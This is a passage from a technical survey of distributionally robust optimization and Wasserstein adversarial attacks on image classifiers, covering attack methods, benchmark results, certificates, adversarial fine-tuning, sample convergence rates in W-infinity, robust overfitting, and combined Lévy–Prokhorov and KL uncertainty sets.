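Before 2023, even the papers that trained networks against distributional attacks tested them with pointwise ones. In their 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues turned the small-budget expansion from the previous section into an attack. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss at every test image. With a W2 limit over the data and the ℓ∞ norm on images, it then changes every pixel value of an image z by

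α · g(z)/G

in whichever direction raises the loss. Here α is the step size, g(z) again measures how steep the loss is at z, and G is the root mean square of g over the test set. If the perturbations together exceed the budget, the attack shrinks them all by the same factor. Under W∞ the ratio g(z)/G drops out, which leaves projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard pointwise attack.

To check its budget, the attack pairs each clean image with its own perturbed version. This can overstate the W2 distance but never understate it, so the perturbed distribution always lies in the ball. Computing the distance exactly would require finding the best coupling of clean and perturbed images, which takes a lot of computation.

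The attack works well only with a suitable loss. An attacker who shares out a budget should use none of it on images the network already misclassifies, but cross-entropy keeps rising as those images are perturbed further. So does the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that compares the true label's score with the highest rival score and divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Bai and colleagues set the DLR to zero on misclassified images, so its gradient vanishes there and the attack uses the budget on other images.

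They tested the attack on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist pointwise attacks. RobustBench ranks its models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of pointwise attacks. At the time, the collection held 60 CIFAR-10 networks for ℓ∞ attacks and 20 for ℓ2 attacks. The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Limit | Attack | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | ℓ2 budget 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
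| W∞ | AutoAttack | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| W2 | Distributional, cross-entropy | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| W2 | Distributional, DLR | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| W2 | Distributional, rectified DLR | 45.46 | 61.69 |

The 79.00% figure cannot be the robust accuracy under W2, because AutoAttack had already cut accuracy to 57.66% with perturbations that the W2 budget also allows. Only the rectified loss made the W2 attack clearly stronger than the pointwise attack, by 12 points for ℓ∞ and 14 for ℓ2.

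The most robust ℓ∞ network under AutoAttack, a large model from 2023, had a clean accuracy of 93.26%. Its accuracy fell to 70.69% under the W∞ attack and 55.17% under the W2 attack. At the smaller budget of 2/255, it was 89.72% under W∞ and 82.88% under W2.

The ranking of the networks also changed. A 2021 model that ranked fourth under W∞, with 66.11%, came first under W2, with 59.34%. Part of this change may be due to the attack, because the W2 figures come from a single attack method, which may work better against some networks than others.

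### Finding errors first and allocating mass afterwards

The 2023 attack jointly computes where to move each image and how much budget to give it. Le and colleagues compute these separately. They posted a first version of their attack in October 2025, and their 2026 revision, *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, has a new method and new experiments.

The revised attack first collects candidate points for each input. The clean input is always a candidate, so the attacker can leave the input unchanged. To find errors, the search starts at a correctly classified input and picks the rival labels with the highest scores: three for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ten for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. For each rival, it takes up to 16 steps of size ε/4 in the direction that most quickly raises the rival's score relative to the true label's.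 The search can therefore reach points 4ε from the clean input, well outside the W∞ budget.

When a step first lands on an error, the boundary must lie between that point and the one before it. The search halves this interval eight times, always keeping the half that runs from a correct point to an error. It then records the error at the end of the final interval. If several rivals lead to errors, only the closest error becomes a candidate.

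Other attacks can also supply candidates. Le and colleagues run such an attack with budgets of ε and 4ε, then bisect the line from the clean input to each error it returns.

The second stage decides how much of each input's probability goes to each of its candidates. Let w_ij be the mass that moves from input i to candidate j, d_ij the distance between them, and ℓ_ij the zero-one loss at the candidate. For N equally weighted inputs and finite p, the attack solves the linear program

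maximize Σ w_ij ℓ_ij subject to w_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j w_ij = 1/N for every i, and Σ w_ij d_ij^p ≤ ε^p.

With a single error candidate for each input, this is the knapsack problem from the previous section, except that the distances are estimates. Under W∞, the last constraint becomes w_ij = 0 whenever d_ij > ε, so the attacker picks the worst candidate within distance ε of each input.

The four-point example, with positive inputs at 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0 and a threshold at 0, shows how the two attacks differ. With a W2 budget of 0.5, one full step of the 2023 attack on the hinge loss moves each of the first three inputs 0.577 to the left. The first two move farther than necessary to cross the threshold, but the third stops at 0.323, still on the correct side, so the error is 0.5. The new search follows the score instead of the loss, in steps of 0.125, and reaches the threshold from all four inputs,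 taking all sixteen steps to get there from 2.0. The linear program then finds an error of 0.751, which matches the true worst case to three decimals.

### Results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Le and colleagues compared the attacks on one ResNet-18, a fairly small network, for each dataset. They used all 10,000 test images of each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 ImageNet validation images, and measured distances between images in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives accuracy in percent and running time in minutes on one H100 GPU. "Reallocated" means that the named attack supplied the candidates and the linear program then distributed the mass among them.

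| Limit and attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.59 | 65.45 | 52.92 |
| W∞, AutoAttack | 55.54 (104) | 27.68 (45) | 25.26 (50) |
| W∞, new search, reallocated | 58.54 (4) | 29.94 (4) | 26.80 (10) |
| W2, 2023 attack | 46.71 (5) | 14.52 (4) | 15.26 (44) |
| W2, 2023 attack, reallocated | 31.42 (5) | 8.14 (4) | 8.29 (44) |
| W2, AutoAttack, reallocated | 34.96 (104) | 10.80 (45) | 7.42 (50) |
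| W2, new search, reallocated | 25.19 (4) | 4.09 (4) | 2.65 (10) |

Under W∞, AutoAttack remains the strongest attack, and reallocation changes the accuracy by at most 0.06 points because the inputs don't share a budget. Under W2, the new search is the strongest attack on all three networks and takes between a fifth and a twenty-fifth of AutoAttack's time. A pointwise attack only has to find an error at any distance within ε. When images share a budget, a smaller perturbation to one leaves more for the others. Applying bisection alone to candidates from other attacks lowered the mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points under W1 and W2.

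The CIFAR-10 network in this table also appeared in the 2023 experiments, where its accuracy under W2 was 46.58%. Replacing the W∞ limit with a W2 limit then seemed to lower its accuracy by about 9 points. With the new attack, the drop is at least 30 points. The large 2023 network whose accuracy under W2 was 55.17% now reaches at most 38.32%.

These losses do not depend on replacing a few images outright, although a W2 budget allows it. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the new attack turns 59.4% of the images into errors. Their squared moves must fit within the budget, so their root mean square move is at most ε/√0.594, or about 10.4/255. That is only 30% more than the pointwise limit, though a single image may move by up to 32/255.

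The pattern holds for larger networks. On all 18 models, the new search gave the lowest W2 accuracy, with one tie on an undefended network where every attack reduced accuracy to zero. A 2024 CIFAR-10 model with 93.68% clean accuracy kept 73.82% under the strongest W∞ attack tried on it, 42.57% under W2 and 28.53% under W1. The new search was not always the strongest under W1. On the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet ResNet-18s, candidates from the 2023 attack reduced accuracy to zero.

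### What a certificate has to add

Each of these figures is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack produces only one distribution in the ball and robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all of them. The linear program finds the best allocation for the candidates it is given, but it cannot use an error that the search missed, and it uses more of the budget than necessary when a closer error exists.

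To bound the worst-case error from above, we would need to prove, for each input i, that no perturbation within some radius r_i changes the prediction. If we use these radii as the distances in the knapsack problem, we never overestimate the budget an error requires, so the solution is at least as large as the worst-case error.

Such a certificate must be tighter to give an accurate result for finite orders than for W∞. Suppose the certified radii in the four-point example are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, while the true distances are 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0. With a W∞ budget of 0.5, the certified error depends only on which radii exceed 0.5. Two of them do, so the certified error is 0.5, which matches the true error. With a W2 budget of 0.5, errors on the first three inputs use 0.115 of the squared budget of 0.25, and the remaining 0.135 allows errors on a further 0.135 of the mass. The certified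 error is then 0.885, well above the true 0.751.

The October 2025 version of the attack paper, *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, also bounds the loss directly, using the W1 bound from the previous section, which is the clean loss plus ε times a Lipschitz constant L. This bound can be loose for a non-convex loss, even in one dimension. Suppose the loss is symmetric about 0, with slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope 1/2 beyond 1, and all the data are at 2. Then L is 1, so the bound allows a rise of ε, but the worst mean loss rises by only ε/2. The known bounds on L are also very large for Transformers. With Euclidean distance, the paper's bound on L grows like n^(H/2) for input dimension n and H blocks, so doubling the input dimension of a 12-block network would multiply it by 64.

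Bai and colleagues derived a much faster estimate of accuracy under attack from the loss. Suppose a network classifies 90% of the images correctly, with a mean loss of 0.2 on those and 2.2 on its errors. The overall mean loss is then 0.4. If an attack raises it to 0.6, and the mean loss within each group does not fall, the accuracy is still at least 80%. Bai and colleagues used the gradient to predict the rise in loss, and their calculation took about half a second for 100 images on a mid-sized network, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack.

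The result holds only up to an error of o(ε), and it assumes that a small attack hardly changes the distribution within either group. At 8/255 the gradient underestimates the rise in loss, and for some networks the supposed lower bound was higher than the accuracy measured with AutoAttack. The bound therefore gives a quick estimate for small budgets but does not certify robustness.

### Fine-tuning against W2 attacks

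In 2025, Bai and colleagues trained networks against their attack. They started from TRADES, a 2019 method that minimizes the clean loss plus a penalty for predictions that change under a pointwise attack, and replaced the pointwise budget with a W2 budget. The attack uses the rectified DLR loss, but the network is trained with cross-entropy because the rectified loss is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient there.

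Sharing out a budget is awkward in training, because the network sees one batch of images at a time and the right division depends on the whole dataset. Bai and colleagues estimate G from a random tenth of the training data and give a batch the budget

ε_B = ε · G_B/G,

where G_B is the root mean square of g within the batch. Batches with steeper losses get more, and if the network stayed fixed, the batch budgets would together respect the overall limit. The attacker can no longer correct the division between batches, so this attack is weaker than one on the whole dataset, by up to 7 points of accuracy.

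The table shows the accuracies, in percent, of five RobustBench networks before and after fine-tuning, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The fine-tuning used only original CIFAR-10 images and lasted at most 20 epochs (passes through the data).

| Network and its original training data | Clean | W∞ | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, CIFAR-10 only | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| 2024, CIFAR-10 only | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
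| 2020, extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 2023, 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 2023, 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

All five networks gained accuracy under W2 and lost some on clean images. The two that had been trained only on CIFAR-10 also improved under W∞, while the other three lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points. Bai and colleagues link these losses to the return to a much smaller dataset. They suggest training from scratch against both kinds of attack at once, but did not try it because of the computation required.

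The W2 gains are less certain than they look in the table, because the networks were tested only against a 20-step version of the paper's own attack. Before fine-tuning, the two networks with synthetic data scored 53.16% and 52.14% on that test, but Le and colleagues later lowered their scores to 35.17% and 34.73% with a stronger attack. An improvement of 4 or 5 points could therefore reflect resistance to one particular attack. Retesting the fine-tuned networks with the stronger attack would settle this.

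### Hedging with uncertain prices

An average limit also suits problems without a real attacker, where the perturbation represents errors in a model of the world. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) study such a case in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*. A bank that has sold an option can trade the underlying asset to offset what it may have to pay. In deep hedging, a neural network learns from simulated price paths how much of the asset to hold at each date. They measure the distance between two paths by the largest price difference at any date.

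He and colleagues first attacked a network trained in the usual way, on paths from the Heston model, in which volatility is random. The loss, the CVaR of the hedging result, rose from 1.93 without an attack to 2.45 at a budget of 0.1 and 8.07 at 0.5. At budgets below 0.1, the attack hardly changed the covariances between prices at different dates, so a routine check of the simulated data could easily miss it.

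They then trained networks on both clean and attacked paths, and tested them on a million new, unperturbed paths. Adversarial training helped most when the training sample was small. With 5,000 training paths, it gave a mean loss of 2.86, compared with 6.21 for ordinary training, while with 100,000 paths both methods gave about 1.95. On real share prices of five companies from March 2020 onwards, an adversarially trained strategy did best for each company, but this is weak evidence compared with the simulations because each company has only one price path.

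## Can a finite sample stand in for the true distribution?

A model that resists attacks on its training sample is useful only if it also resists them on new data. Let P be the true distribution of inputs and labels, and let Pₙ be the empirical distribution of n independent examples from it. Much of DRO uses a ball around Pₙ with a radius chosen to make the ball large enough to contain P. If the ball does contain P, the largest expected loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss. For a W∞ ball, this approach works only under strict conditions on P, so most guarantees for W∞ do not rely on the ball containing P.

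### Two jobs for one radius

In the earlier sections, the radius ε represented an attacker's strength. Collecting more data doesn't weaken an attacker who can change every pixel value by 8/255, so ε stays fixed. A radius that covers sampling error should instead shrink as n grows.

Under W∞ the two radii simply add up. If W∞(P, Pₙ) ≤ r, then by the triangle inequality every distribution within ε of P is within ε + r of Pₙ. For every classifier, this gives

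adversarial risk on P with budget ε ≤ adversarial risk on Pₙ with budget ε + r.

But r is often large. Suppose P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and a sample of 100 has 51 points at 0 and 49 at 1. A mass of 0.01 has to move a distance of 1, so the W1 distance between the sample and P is 0.01 and the W2 distance is 0.1, but the W∞ distance is 1. A W∞ ball around the sample that contains P therefore lets the attacker move every input from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

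If the true distribution puts equal mass on two points a distance 1 apart, the W∞ distance between it and the sample is 1 unless the sample splits exactly in half. An even split becomes less likely with more data, with a probability of 8% for 100 points and 0.8% for 10,000. Over the same range, the average W1 distance falls from 0.04 to 0.004.

Fixed labels cause a further problem, this time for every order p. If cats make up 60% of the true distribution P and 61% of the sample, no ball of finite radius around the sample contains P, because every distribution in the ball has the sample's label proportions. To cover sampling error, one must therefore treat each class separately or make the distance between different labels finite.

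### How fast samples converge in W∞

García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, prove that W∞(P, Pₙ) does go to zero under two conditions. The inputs must fill a bounded, connected region of ℝ^d with a reasonably regular boundary, and the density of P must lie between two positive constants everywhere in that region. With probability approaching 1, the distance is then at most a constant times

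(ln n)^(3/4) / n^(1/2) for d = 2, and (ln n / n)^(1/d) for d ≥ 3.

No faster rate is possible in general. For finite p and d ≥ 3, the Wp distance between the empirical and true distributions is of order n^(−1/d) under weaker conditions than W∞ requires, so W∞ adds only a logarithmic factor when its stronger conditions hold.

The logarithm comes from holes in the sample. If a million points are spread uniformly at random over a cube divided into about 145,000 equal cells, the average cell contains seven points, but about 145 cells are empty. The mass of P at the centre of an empty cell has to travel at least half a cell's width to reach a sample point. The empty cells contain only a thousandth of the mass, so they have little effect on an average such as W1, but a single one is enough to determine W∞.

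In one dimension, Liu, Liu and Lu (2018), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance*, need only a lower bound on the density. If it is at least λ everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1, then

Prob( W∞(P, Pₙ) ≥ t/λ ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

In one dimension, W∞ is the largest difference between the quantiles of the sample and those of the true distribution. When the true density is at least λ, an error of t in the cumulative probabilities shifts a quantile by at most t/λ. For 1,000 examples drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the distance is below 0.043 with probability at least 95%.

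The empirical distribution converges more slowly in Wasserstein-infinity distance where the data are thin. Sampling error typically leaves a surplus of mass of order n^(−1/2) on one side of any point. If the density near a point vanishes like the k-th power of the distance to it, an interval of length t beside the point holds a mass of only about t^(k+1), so the surplus must spread over a length of about n^(−1/(2(k+1))). Liu, Liu and Lu prove this rate up to a logarithmic factor. For k = 1 it is roughly n^(−1/4).

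If the true distribution's support has a gap, the W∞ distance between the sample and the distribution does not converge to zero. Liu, Liu and Lu give an example on [0, 1], with density 3/2 on the outer thirds and zero on the middle third. Unless exactly half the sample falls on each side, some mass must cross the gap, which is 1/3 wide, so W∞ is at least 1/3. For an unbounded distribution such as a Gaussian, the W∞ distance to any finite sample is infinite.

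Photographs are unlikely to meet these conditions, because they do not fill a connected region of pixel space with a density bounded away from zero. Even if they did, the dimension would be a problem. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 26 dimensions, far fewer than their 3,072 pixel values. But at d = 26, halving n^(−1/d) takes 2^26, or about 67 million, times as much data. The same rate applies to W1 and W2, so no Wasserstein ball that must contain P is practical for images.

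### A guarantee for balls that miss the truth

*A data-driven approach to multi-stage stochastic linear optimization* (Bertsimas, Shtern and Sturt, 2018) nevertheless uses W∞ balls to deal with sampling error. A planner makes decisions in several stages and learns more about demand, prices or weather between stages. A decision rule specifies each decision as a function of what the planner has observed so far. The data are N sample paths, such as the past demand for N similar products. The method looks for the rule with the lowest average cost when every path moves to the worst point within ε_N of it, and the rule must be feasible at every point within ε_N of any sample path. By the identity from the second section, this is DRO over a W∞ ball.

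The perturbations prevent memorization. In one example, a supplier can produce units for $1 after seeing the preorders or for $2 after seeing the regular orders. Without perturbations, the best rule on the sample looks up the preorder figure in the data and produces exactly what that product went on to sell, at $1 a unit. For a preorder figure that is not in the data, it produces nothing, so it is useless for a new product. With perturbations, past products with nearly equal preorders but different later sales have overlapping balls. The same preorder figure can then come from any of these products, so the rule has to balance their different outcomes.

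The guarantee does not require the ball to contain P. It sets the radius to ε_N = κ·N^(−1/max(3, d+1)) for some constant κ > 0, and it assumes light tails, which a Gaussian has and an exponential distribution does not. Bertsimas and colleagues first show that the probability of a new path falling outside all N balls tends to zero. They then prove that, once N is large enough, every measurable function f satisfies

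E_P[ f(ξ)·1{ξ is in some ball} ] ≤ (1/N) Σ (largest f in ball j) + M_N · (largest |f| in any ball),

where ξ is a new path and M_N = N^(−1/((d+1)(d+2))) · ln N, which also tends to zero.

The example with 51 and 49 points shows why the last term is needed. The true mean of f differs from the sample mean by 0.01·(f(1) − f(0)), and no small W∞ ball can correct this difference. The difference is small as long as f is bounded, and the last term covers it.

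The optimal cost on the sample therefore ends up between two bounds. The lower bound is the optimal cost when the rule may ignore an arbitrarily small share of the probability. The upper bound is the cost when the rule must also be feasible slightly beyond the support of P (the smallest closed set with probability one). When the two agree, the method converges to the true optimum. This result holds only in the limit. For d = 1 and a million sample paths, M_N is 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38, so the correction is larger than the largest cost.

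The two limits can differ when a decision has to be a whole number. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 1, and a planner must choose a whole number at least as large as any demand. The right answer is 1. With 1,000 observations and a radius of 0.1, the balls around the observations extend to about 1.1, so the method gives 2. As the number of observations N grows, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/3), but the largest observation approaches 1 much faster, so the balls still extend past 1 and the method still gives 2.

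For these problems, W∞ has an advantage over finite orders because the rule only has to be feasible near the data. A W_p adversary with finite p can move a tiny share of the mass any distance, so the rule would have to be feasible at every point the planner has not ruled out in advance.

Bertsimas, Shtern and Sturt (2019), in *Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization*, prove convergence for two-stage problems with any radius that shrinks to zero, without assuming light tails. The result also covers a practical approximation with a separate linear rule in each ball. It assumes that for some first-stage decision, a linear rule is feasible near every corner of the set of possible outcomes. They could not tell whether this assumption follows from their others.

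In *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?*, Dai and Ho (2026) show that the condition follows from the others if as many edges meet at every corner of the set as the set has dimensions. A box has this property, but a square pyramid does not, because four edges meet at its tip. For every set without the property, they construct a problem in which the condition fails.

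### Small changes in the data, large changes in the best classifier

These theorems rely on a shrinking radius, but an attacker's budget stays fixed. A fixed budget causes no difficulty for a single classifier because, by the identity, its adversarial risk on a sample is the average of the worst-case loss over n independent examples. The law of large numbers therefore applies in any dimension. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the robust accuracy is at most half a percentage point. Problems arise when the learner uses the sample to choose the classifier.

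Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally common classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The attacker can move each point a distance of up to 1 in the ℓ1 norm, which is enough to reach the origin. If the attacker moves all three points there, the learner can only guess the class, and the lowest adversarial risk is 2/3.

If the third class is moved to (−1 − 1/n, 0), its ℓ1 distance to each of the other classes is 2 + 1/n. This is slightly too far for the attacker to bring it together with either of them, so the learner can always classify it correctly. The attacker can still move the other two classes to the same point, where the learner misclassifies half of their combined mass, so the lowest risk is 1/3. As n grows, the data approach the original three points, where the lowest risk is 2/3, but the risk stays at 1/3 for every n.

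The best classifier also changes abruptly. It must give each class a probability of 1/3 at the origin for the original data, but it must give the third class a probability of zero there once the data are moved, however slightly.

Sampling alone can change the lowest adversarial risk from 1/2 to 0, even with two classes. Let class 0 be uniform on a vertical line segment and class 1 uniform on a parallel segment exactly 2ε to its right, with Euclidean distance. Every point then has a partner of the other class at the same height, 2ε away, so the attacker can merge the classes completely and no classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/2. In a random sample, however, no two points have the same height, so points of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, and the lowest adversarial risk on the sample is 0 for every n.

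In both examples, the risk is higher for the limiting distribution than for the distributions that converge to it. Kim and Kwon note that the risk can jump only upward in the limit, because the lowest adversarial risk is upper semicontinuous in the data. A large sample can therefore make a classification problem look much easier than it is, but not much harder.

### Smoother costs for the attacker

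To avoid these jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the hard limit with a penalty on each move, as Sinha and colleagues do. A typical penalty is (d(x, x′)/ε)^p with p > 1. Among other conditions, the penalty must be continuous and strictly convex, and it must grow faster than the distance.

Their first central limit theorem describes how the lowest penalized risk R(Pₙ) varies from sample to sample:

√n · ( R(Pₙ) − E[R(Pₙ)] ) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance Var_P(g).

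When the learner uses the best classifier, the attacker chooses the move that minimizes the probability of a correct answer plus a penalty for the move, and g(x, y) is this minimum. Since g lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so for 10,000 examples the standard deviation of R(Pₙ) is at most about 0.005. But the theorem compares R(Pₙ) with its average, which can be lower than the true value R(P) because the learner adapts the classifier to each sample.

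In the second theorem, adding random noise to the inputs, both in the sample and in the true distribution, removes this bias. The difference between the two smoothed risks, multiplied by √n, then converges to a normal distribution with mean zero.

Both theorems require the best g to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove that it is for two classes whose inputs have densities and connected supports, provided the best attack does not pair all the mass of both classes. The best attack is unique for any number of classes if their inputs have densities. Under the hard limit, it may not be unique. In the example above, once the third class has moved, the attacker can send the other two to any point within reach of both.

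They also bound the excess risk, which is the gap between the true risk of the classifier that is best on the sample and the lowest possible true risk, by a constant times W1(P, Pₙ), where changing a label counts as a distance of 1. If P has a finite third moment, the expected excess risk is of order n^(−1/2) for d = 1, n^(−1/2)·√(ln n) for d = 2 and n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3. The transport cost therefore only has to describe the attacker, because the W1 distance accounts for the sampling error separately.

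None of these results covers the hard W∞ limit, where points can move freely up to ε but no farther. Raising p brings the penalty on movement closer to this limit but weakens the guarantees. Suppose two equally common classes each sit at a single point, 2s apart. Under the hard limit, the lowest risk is 1/2 if s ≤ ε and 0 otherwise. With the penalty, it is the larger of 0 and 1/2 − (s/ε)^p, which is continuous in s. Its steepest slope is 1.4/ε for p = 2 and 10.4/ε for p = 20, so a small error in the data can change the risk far more when p is large.

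### Robust overfitting

Kim and Kwon leave neural networks to future work, so the evidence for networks comes from training runs. During adversarial training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training data but peaks and then falls on the test data. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in 2020 as robust overfitting.

Liu, Wang and colleagues measured it over 200 epochs of standard adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives robust test accuracy in percent against a 10-step PGD attack, averaged over three runs. WideResNet-28-10 is a larger network than ResNet-18.

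| Data and network | Highest during training | After the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 55.6 | 48.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 29.4 | 21.9 |

The decline began shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. The highest values are slightly inflated because they were chosen on the test data, but a fall of about 7 points is far larger than the sampling error on 10,000 test images. Limiting the average perturbation instead of each one hardly helped. One such training method fell from 53.2% to 46.6% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network.

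In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 overfitted more at the larger budgets.

Liu, Wang and colleagues name sampling error as a primary cause of robust overfitting. It must play some part, because a network trained on the true distribution would have no gap between training and test data. But sampling error is present from the first epoch, so it alone cannot explain why robust accuracy rises and then falls.

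*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracks the test images that a network classified robustly at its peak but not at the end of training. The network still classifies these images correctly without an attack, but the decision boundary has moved closer to them. According to the paper, the network keeps the useful features it has learned but also memorizes noise in the training images, which distorts the boundary elsewhere. The two parallel segments are an extreme case of the same problem, because a classifier there can be robust at every training point and still have a true adversarial risk of at least 1/2.

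Other explanations focus on what the network learns about each class, or on the amount of data and the network size that robust classification needs. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews several of them, along with work on the stability of training. The explanations are compatible with one another, and none rules out sampling error as the underlying problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues address sampling error directly by giving the uncertainty set a second budget for it.

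## What changes if the attacker can also reweight data or replace some of it?

An attacker who can replace a share ρ of the data, besides moving every input by up to ε, can raise the worst-case error to as much as ρ above the adversarial risk. An attacker who can only reweight examples causes no errors if the classifier gets the whole sample right. Neither kind of change fits in a small W∞ ball. In the previous section's two-point example, the sample weights were off by only 0.01, yet the W∞ distance was 1. Several authors therefore combine a limit on movement with a limit on reweighting, so that a small sampling error counts as a small change.

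### Changing the weights

The usual measure of reweighting is a φ-divergence. Let φ be a convex function with φ(1) = 0, and let w(z) be the factor by which Q multiplies the weight that P gives to z. Then

D_φ(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(w(z))].

If Q gives mass to a set where P has none, no such factor exists, and the divergence is infinite. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses φ(t) = t ln t, and the χ² divergence uses φ(t) = (t − 1)². When P is a sample of n equally weighted points and Q gives them the weights q₁, …, qₙ, the formulas become

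KL(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ ln(n qᵢ) and χ²(Q‖P) = n Σ (qᵢ − 1/n)².

No distribution in a KL ball around a sample puts mass on new inputs, because the sample gives them zero mass and moving even a millionth of the mass there makes the divergence infinite. Birrell and Shen (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that these sets cannot represent adversarial attacks, which create new inputs.

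In the four-point example, the classifier labels the inputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0 correctly, so the error stays at 0 under any reweighting. The worst-case error over the W∞ ball with ε = 0.5 is 0.5. Reweighting can still raise a surrogate loss. Giving the inputs weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 raises the mean hinge loss from 0.4 to 0.56, at a KL divergence of 0.106 and a χ² divergence of 0.2 from the original sample. No reweighting can raise the mean hinge loss above 0.9, the largest loss in the sample.

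Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence allows new inputs, because KL(P‖Q) is finite as long as Q keeps some mass at every sample point. If Q scales all the sample weights down by the same factor and puts a share s of the mass on new inputs, the divergence is −ln(1 − s). A radius of 0.1 therefore allows up to 9.5% of the mass to go to new inputs, so the worst-case error in the example is 0.095.

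This second order suits sampling error. If the data come from Q, the probability that a sample of size n looks like P′ is roughly e^(−n·KL(P′‖Q)), so a ball of radius r contains the distributions under which the sample is not too improbable. But if the true distribution is continuous, its KL divergence from a finite sample is infinite in both orders, so a set meant to contain it must also let the data points move somewhat.

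### Replacing a share of the data

Suppose the attacker in the four-point example can move every input by up to 0.5 and can also put 10% of the mass anywhere. The attacker first moves 0.1 and 0.4 across the threshold, which gives an error of 0.5. Moving 10% of the mass from 0.9 or 2.0, where the classifier is still right, to a point where it is wrong then raises the error to 0.6.

A transport cost from the first section, 1 for each unit of mass that moves farther than ε and 0 for the rest, describes both this attack and the W∞ ball. The lowest total cost of turning P into Q is the share of the mass that has to move too far:

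LP_ε(P, Q) = inf over γ of γ( d(z, z′) > ε ).

The Lévy–Prokhorov ball is the set of all Q with LP_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ. At ρ = 0, no mass may move farther than ε, which gives the W∞ ball. At ε = 0, mass moved any distance counts toward ρ, which gives a total variation ball. The classical Lévy–Prokhorov metric, from 1956, uses one number to limit both the distance and the share of mass that may exceed it. It is the smallest ε for which some coupling moves at most a share ε of the mass farther than ε.

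Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* that two steps can produce every distribution in the ball. The first step moves all mass by at most ε, and the second moves a share of at most ρ anywhere. Given a coupling, the first step makes its moves of length at most ε and the second makes the longer ones. Conversely, the two steps always produce a distribution in the ball, because only the mass moved in the second step, a share of at most ρ, can end up farther than ε from its starting point.

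A move longer than ε counts the same whether it goes slightly beyond ε or across the whole data space. A label change also counts the same, because the distance between different labels is infinite. The ball can therefore represent wrong labels, and it can contain a distribution with 60% cats when the sample has 61%. But the worst-case loss may be infinite when the loss function is unbounded. With the hinge loss, inputs between −1 and 3, and fixed labels, the attacker moves a tenth of the mass from 2.0 to −1, which raises the mean loss from the W∞ value of 0.775 to 0.975.

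Aolaritei and colleagues apply the ball to conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. A score measures how badly a label fits an input, and the set contains every label whose score is below a threshold. Without a shift in the data, the 90% quantile of the scores gives a set that contains the true label 90% of the time. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance, the threshold that keeps this guarantee over the whole ball is

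(the quantile at level 0.9 + ρ) + kε.

With ρ = 0.05, the threshold is the 95% quantile plus kε. Once ρ reaches 0.1, the attacker can make a tenth of the scores arbitrarily high, and no finite threshold works. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same correction for safe planning.

### Three budgets in one set

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, combined a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with a KL ball. Their set contains every Q for which some intermediate distribution P′ satisfies

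LP_ε(Pₙ, P′) ≤ ρ and KL(P′‖Q) ≤ r,

where Pₙ is the training sample. The budget ε covers perturbations of every test input, ρ covers training examples that someone has tampered with, and r covers sampling error. With ρ = r = 0, the set is the W∞ ball, and training against it is ordinary adversarial training.

In the four-point example with ε = 0.5, the worst-case errors are as follows.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.1 |
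|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.713 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.796 |

A KL radius of 0.1 is large for a single classifier. With 10,000 examples and a classifier chosen in advance, r = 0.0003 is enough for a bound that holds with 95% probability. This radius raises an error of 0.5 only to 0.512. Training needs a larger radius because the learner picks the classifier after seeing the sample.

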